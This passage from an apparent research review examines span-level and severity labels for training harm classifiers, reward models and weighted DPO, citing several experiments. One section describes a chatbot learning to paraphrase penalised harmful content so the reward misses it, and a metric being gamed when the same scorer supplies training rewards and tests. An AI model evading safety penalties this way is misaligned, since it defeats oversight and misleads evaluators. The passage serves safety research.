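Such an experiment would have to spend the same amount on each kind of label, so that the cheaper kind could be collected in larger numbers. If marking spans cost three times as much as giving a verdict, a budget for 30,000 verdicts would pay for spans on 10,000 responses, or fewer if the spans were also graded. One classifier would train on the 30,000 verdicts and another on the smaller set with graded spans. Both would need the same underlying model and a test set marked by other annotators. A third classifier could train on the smaller set with the grades removed, to show whether any gain came from the location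 of the harm or from its severity.

The team should report accuracy on complete responses separately from how close to the human onset each classifier stops. It should also count missed harms at each grade, because two classifiers with the same overall F1 could miss different numbers of the worst responses. The classifier trained on verdicts should use a method such as CC++ or SingProbe, because weighting all tokens equally would make it worse at locating harm than it needs to be and so exaggerate the value of the span labels.

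## What span labels and grades do for reward models and preference training

A harm classifier only judges text, but developers also use safety labels to change what a chatbot writes. Span labels could help because one score for a long response doesn't show which words led to it. Experiments on toxicity and question answering support scoring smaller pieces of text. The closest experiment on harmful chatbot responses has promising results, but its test is very small and it lacks important controls.

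### The credit problem

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a chatbot on a reward model's scores. It makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The reward model usually gives its score only after the last token, so it is hard to tell which tokens raised or lowered the score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes this difficulty, which is called the credit assignment problem.

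Suppose the cleaning reply receives a penalty of 6 points. The simplest method divides the penalty equally among the ten clauses. Another method penalises only the three clauses that a majority of annotators marked, each by its average grade, and these averages also add up to 6.

| Clauses | One penalty for the reply | Penalty from span grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 (combine the products) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
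| 7 (use them with the door shut) | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 (the tip) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.2 | 0 |

When the whole reply receives a single penalty, 70% of that penalty falls on clauses that most annotators left unmarked, so training discourages the advice about rinsing as strongly as the instruction to make a toxic gas.

As with classifiers, this error partly averages out over many examples, because safe replies that include advice about rinsing also get good scores. Span grades would mainly let the chatbot learn the same thing from fewer examples.

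Some algorithms also locate the harm without span labels. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, trains a second model to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a clause's credit is its own reward plus the change in this prediction. If the prediction falls from −1 to −5 when clause 6 appears, clause 6 gets −4 even though the penalty arrives only at the end. However, the second model has to learn its predictions from whole-response scores, and it may learn slowly or badly.

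### A reward for each sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more frequent rewards help. The first experiment trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue web text without becoming toxic, using toxicity scores from Perspective API.

One version of the model got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole output. The other got a reward after every sentence, equal to the score of the text before that sentence minus the score of the text including it. If adding the second sentence raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7, the reward for that sentence is −0.6.

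The sentence rewards sum to the whole-output reward, apart from a constant. Both versions therefore had the same total to maximise, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of reward timing. The table gives the highest toxicity among four outputs, averaged over the prompts. It also gives perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model.

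| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the single reward, and they hardly affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training.

The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long responses. The penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour was also three times as strong for the single-reward version, and Wu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity. They chose the penalty strengths to make the two versions similarly fluent, which is a reasonable basis for comparison, but some of the gap in toxicity may come from the difference in penalty.

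### Three kinds of error in answers

The second experiment used human span labels. Workers read answers to factual questions, together with source passages, and marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information, which applied to the whole answer

Two workers labelled each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exact span boundaries, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant text 83% of the time and on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore expanded the marked spans to whole sub-sentences or sentences before training a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one, and the factuality model scores each sentence the same way.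 The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. Training multiplies the three rewards by weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

For comparison, the same workers chose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model built from those choices was used to train another model. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question.

The model with three rewards made fewer errors of every kind than the model trained on preferences. In human comparisons of completeness, it won 19.5% of the time, lost 9.5%, and tied the rest. When annotators judged overall quality on 200 questions, it won 61 (30.5%) and lost 49 (24.5%). If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

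The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of labeling where errors occur from the effect of labeling their type. The preference reward model picked the better answer 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own comparisons, even though it also scored whole answers. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from asking annotators a clearer question.

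### What has held up since

Several later experiments support the idea that a reward works better when training applies it to the relevant tokens. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), two methods calculate the same credit for each of several rewards. One gives every token the sum of these credits, and the other directs each reward's credit to the tokens it concerns. The second method had the best average on all three tasks and with all six models. The tasks included writing database queries, whose answers are easy to check.

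The gains from token-level rewards can be small. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) compares them with whole-sequence rewards, using the same optimiser for both. Token-level rewards raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another.

Human span labels have also proved useful for building preference pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted what they liked and disliked in long answers and gave reasons. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then revised the disliked spans one at a time. The versions before and after each revision formed a pair, and training taught the model to prefer the later one.

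Human judges compared the trained models, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.

| Training data | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Only the first disliked span revised | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 1612 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 |

The last row's 169-point lead over ordinary choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Training on only the original answer and the final revision produced most of that gain, and adding the steps in between made no statistically significant difference. The spans were therefore useful mainly as instructions for writing a better answer, and the experiment gives little evidence that training requires the exact location of each fault.

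Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers to choose one, highlight passages and give reasons, compared with 419 seconds to make the choice alone. This increase is much smaller than the threefold cost that Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimated for toxic spans, because choosing between two long answers already requires careful reading. A team that already collects preferences could therefore add span marks with little extra work, but a team that collects quick safety verdicts probably couldn't.

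Neither Wu and colleagues nor CH-Wang and colleagues had people grade harmful passages. Their results are good evidence for local feedback in general, but they don't show what grading harmful spans would add to a safety reward model.

### Token weights in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Each pair has a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ to the same prompt *x*. For either response, let

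ρ(*y*) = log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. A positive ρ means that training has made the response more likely. DPO minimises

*L* = −log σ(γ[ρ(*y*⁺) − ρ(*y*⁻)]),

where γ sets how strongly changes from the frozen copy count. At the start both values of ρ are 0, so the loss is 0.69. With γ = 0.1, it falls to 0.31 if ρ reaches 5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one.

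The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO pushes down every token of the rejected response. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out that this includes correct facts and calculations that would also be useful in the chosen response. Other researchers have found that the chosen response can also become less likely during DPO.

*From Judgment to Interference* describes a version that uses the Streaming Content Monitor to concentrate the penalty. The monitor gives each rejected token a harm score *s*ₜ, and the method replaces ρ(*y*⁻) with

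Σ *s*ₜ × log[π(*y*ₜ⁻ | earlier text)/π₀(*y*ₜ⁻ | earlier text)].

A token with a score of 1 counts as it does in ordinary DPO, and a token with a score of 0 doesn't count. The chosen response keeps full weight.

If each of the ten clauses were weighted by its vote share, the weights would add up to 3.2 instead of 10. Clauses 6 to 8 would receive 75% of the push against the reply, compared with 30% in ordinary DPO. The total push at the start of training would be 68% smaller.

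### Harmlessness with the monitor's weights

The researchers tested both methods on an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more harmless or more helpful ones. The helpfulness score is for the second question of each two-question conversation in MT-Bench, a standard test.

| Score | Original model | DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
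| Harmlessness: social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Harmlessness: pornography | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Harmlessness: emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 3.90 |
| Harmlessness: physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 7.20 |
| Harmlessness: insults | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Harmlessness: average of the five | 4.46 | 4.90 | 5.89 |
| Helpfulness: second question | 6.16 | 5.03 | 4.91 |

Weighted DPO raised average harmlessness by 1.43 points, more than three times as much as ordinary DPO did. Both methods lowered helpfulness by more than a point on the second question. Over both questions, helpfulness was 5.42 with weighted DPO and 5.61 with ordinary DPO.

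The harmlessness test seems to have been tiny. GPT-4.1 gave whole-number ratings, and all nine averages for emotional harm, physical harm and insults are exact tenths, as they would be with ten responses per category. The other averages fit nine responses for pornography and fourteen for social bias. With ten responses, changing one rating from 1 to 10 raises the average by 0.9. The improvement is consistent across categories, but a test this small can't measure it precisely.

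Even a larger test would leave the cause unclear, because the weights change both where the penalty falls and how large it is. In FineHarm, the monitor's automatically labelled training data, about a third of the words in harmful responses are marked harmful. If the monitor's scores follow those labels, weighted DPO applies about a third of the usual penalty. A smaller penalty might help by itself, since ordinary DPO can also suppress useful text.

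Three controls would help to explain the result:

- Give every rejected token the same weight, equal to the monitor's average score. This keeps the smaller penalty but removes information about location.
- Shuffle the monitor's scores among the tokens of each response. This keeps the mix of high and low weights but puts them in the wrong places.
- Give high weights to all nouns, verbs and adjectives, including those in harmless sentences. This would show whether the monitor adds anything to the grammatical rule behind its labels.

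The paper reports none of these, and it describes the experiment as preliminary.

Research on other token weights makes such controls more important. Dutulescu and colleagues use the same form of weighted DPO, but reduce the penalty on tokens whose suppression would interfere with learning the chosen responses. Their formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it also penalises every rejected token less than DPO does. Without any harm labels, it raised the average score on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering by 0.97 points. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports better alignment from reducing the weight of "high-risk" tokens, meaning those whose probability has moved unusually far from the frozen model's. If such different weights all improve on DPO, an improvement alone doesn't show that a method found the harmful words.

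Other safety methods put the extra weight on different parts of the text. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) emphasises tokens that begin or maintain a refusal, such as "Sorry", and *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) weights a model's reasoning and its final response separately. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) bases its weights on the models' uncertainty. None of these methods requires people to mark harmful spans, so human labels would have to produce better results to justify their cost.

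### Severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

The severity levels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* had at most an indirect role in training the chatbot. Ji and colleagues used them to train a separate moderation classifier, which assigned severity with 85% accuracy. It was much better at recognising moderate harm (F1 of 0.81) than minor harm (0.49) or severe harm (0.67).

The cost model, which supplied the chatbot's safety signal, learned from yes-or-no labels that treated severe and minor harms alike, and from comparisons in which annotators chose the safer of two responses. Under the annotation guidelines, severity can in theory guide this choice, so the severity levels may have affected the comparisons. But annotators also had to choose between responses with the same level.

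The training combined helpfulness and cost in the objective

(reward term − λ × cost term)/(1 + λ).

The two terms have equal weight when λ = 1, and cost gets three-quarters of the weight when λ = 3. The table shows how often the trained models beat their original versions on harmlessness. "Separate judgments" means annotators compared helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and "one judgment" means they made a single overall choice.

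| Original model | *BeaverTails*, separate judgments | *PKU-SafeRLHF*, one judgment | *PKU-SafeRLHF*, separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgments also improved helpfulness, with win rates of 87% to 88% compared with 81% to 84% for a single judgment. The newer dataset did better than *BeaverTails* on both measures, but it also had different prompts and responses, and GPT-4 helped label it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of severity levels.

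The cost model may already have learned something about degree from the comparisons. Its scores followed people's safety grades on a four-point scale, although it never trained directly on severity levels. To test whether severity levels add anything, a team could train a second cost model on the same responses with a larger target for severe harm, and compare the two resulting chatbots.

### Avoiding the marked words

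A chatbot penalised for certain words may learn to express the same idea in other words. If training penalises "combine the products", the chatbot might write "let the two liquids meet" instead. This is a particular concern with FineHarm's labels, because they mark individual content words.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each new response, so it can penalise a paraphrase of a harmful passage if it detects the same meaning. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of responses, which may never include the paraphrase. In both cases, a team can reduce the risk of missing paraphrases by marking whole clauses and by repeatedly collecting new responses from the trained chatbot.

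People or an independent classifier should then judge the results. In the GPT-2 experiment, Perspective API supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. If the model had learned to be insulting in ways that Perspective API misses, this would have counted as an improvement on the test.

### Errors in span boundaries

Ending a span one clause too late penalises harmless advice, and ending it too early leaves some of the harmful text unpenalised. Random boundary errors partly cancel over many responses, but if annotators always include the sentence before the dangerous advice, the chatbot will learn to avoid that sentence too.

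Wu and colleagues expanded marks to whole sub-sentences and sentences. They also discarded relevance errors shorter than five words, which they found carried little information. A safety team shouldn't discard short spans this way, because the toxic spans in the SemEval news comments averaged 2.29 words.

Revision is less sensitive to exact span boundaries. Annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' data had negligible agreement on exact spans, partly because they weren't asked to mark every fault. But the model could change text outside a marked span when it revised an answer, so a mark only had to point to the problem. Revision can also produce pairs of almost identical answers. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on such pairs, and the researchers mostly used another training loss.

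### Harm without a marked span

If a dangerous recipe has no step that most annotators mark, a reward based only on spans does not penalize it. Weighted DPO has the same problem. When the monitor gives every token in a rejected response a score near 0, training still makes the chosen response more likely but does little to make the rejected one less likely.

Wu and colleagues' results show that a fault can become more common when no reward penalises it. When they removed the relevance reward, the share of sub-sentences that their relevance model classified as free of error fell from 52% to 25%, and answers became 76% longer. The model copied large amounts of the source passages because the other rewards still favoured complete and accurate answers.

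Rewarding every clean clause can make a harmful reply score higher than a refusal. If each clean clause adds 1 and each harmful clause subtracts 1, the cleaning reply scores 7 − 3 = 4, while a one-clause refusal scores 1. This scoring suits factual questions that need a full answer, but it is a bad choice for safety.

A better design takes the total penalty from a grade for the whole response and uses the spans only to divide it. Padding the response then wouldn't change the total. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) similarly divides a response's reward among its sentences, with shares that add up to 1. If the cleaning reply has a grade of 3, dividing the penalty by the average span grades would give clauses 6, 7 and 8 penalties of 1.1, 1.4 and 0.5. A four-step recipe with a grade of 3 and one linked group of spans would get 0.75 per step. A hateful story with a grade of 3 and no marked passage would have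 its penalty spread over the whole text.

This still requires someone to recognise that the response is harmful. It also applies some of the penalty to a story's harmless sentences. That is the original credit problem, but it now affects only responses where annotators couldn't locate the harm.

### Should agreement set the size of the penalty?

A vote share is easy to use as a penalty because it is a number between 0 and 1. But training would then penalise a severe hazard only lightly if few annotators recognised it. The average grade has the same problem. If one of five annotators grades a span 3 and the others grade it 0, the average is 0.6, the same as for a mild insult that three annotators grade 1 and two grade 0.

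The monitor's weights have a related weakness, because a classifier's confidence doesn't measure severity either.

The average would be reasonable if the vote share were the probability that a clause is harmful, because multiplying it by the grade would give the expected harm. A 20% chance of a grade 3 harm would then deserve a penalty of 0.6. But the vote share is a poor estimate of that probability when four annotators don't know that two products react to form a dangerous gas.

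Some teams leave disputed examples out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of responses and excluded pairs from reward-model training when even the three closest judgments differed by more than 2 points. This prevents a reward model from learning an average rating that no annotator gave. In safety data, the same rule would also remove hazards that only one expert noticed, and the chatbot would get no penalty for them.

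Another option is to train the reward model on the average grade among the annotators who marked a clause, and give disputed clauses less weight in the loss. The target for the lone grade of 3 would then stay at 3. But the target for clauses 3 and 4 of the cleaning reply, which only Annotator E marked, would be 1, so the reward model could learn to penalise the name of an ordinary cleaning product.

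A reviewer should therefore settle factual disputes before training, so that the penalty is the full grade if the hazard is real and 0 if it isn't. For disputes about values, such as whether a joke is offensive, a team may reasonably choose a smaller penalty when fewer people object. It should treat that as a policy about how much weight to give a minority, because the vote share doesn't measure how much the people who object would be hurt.
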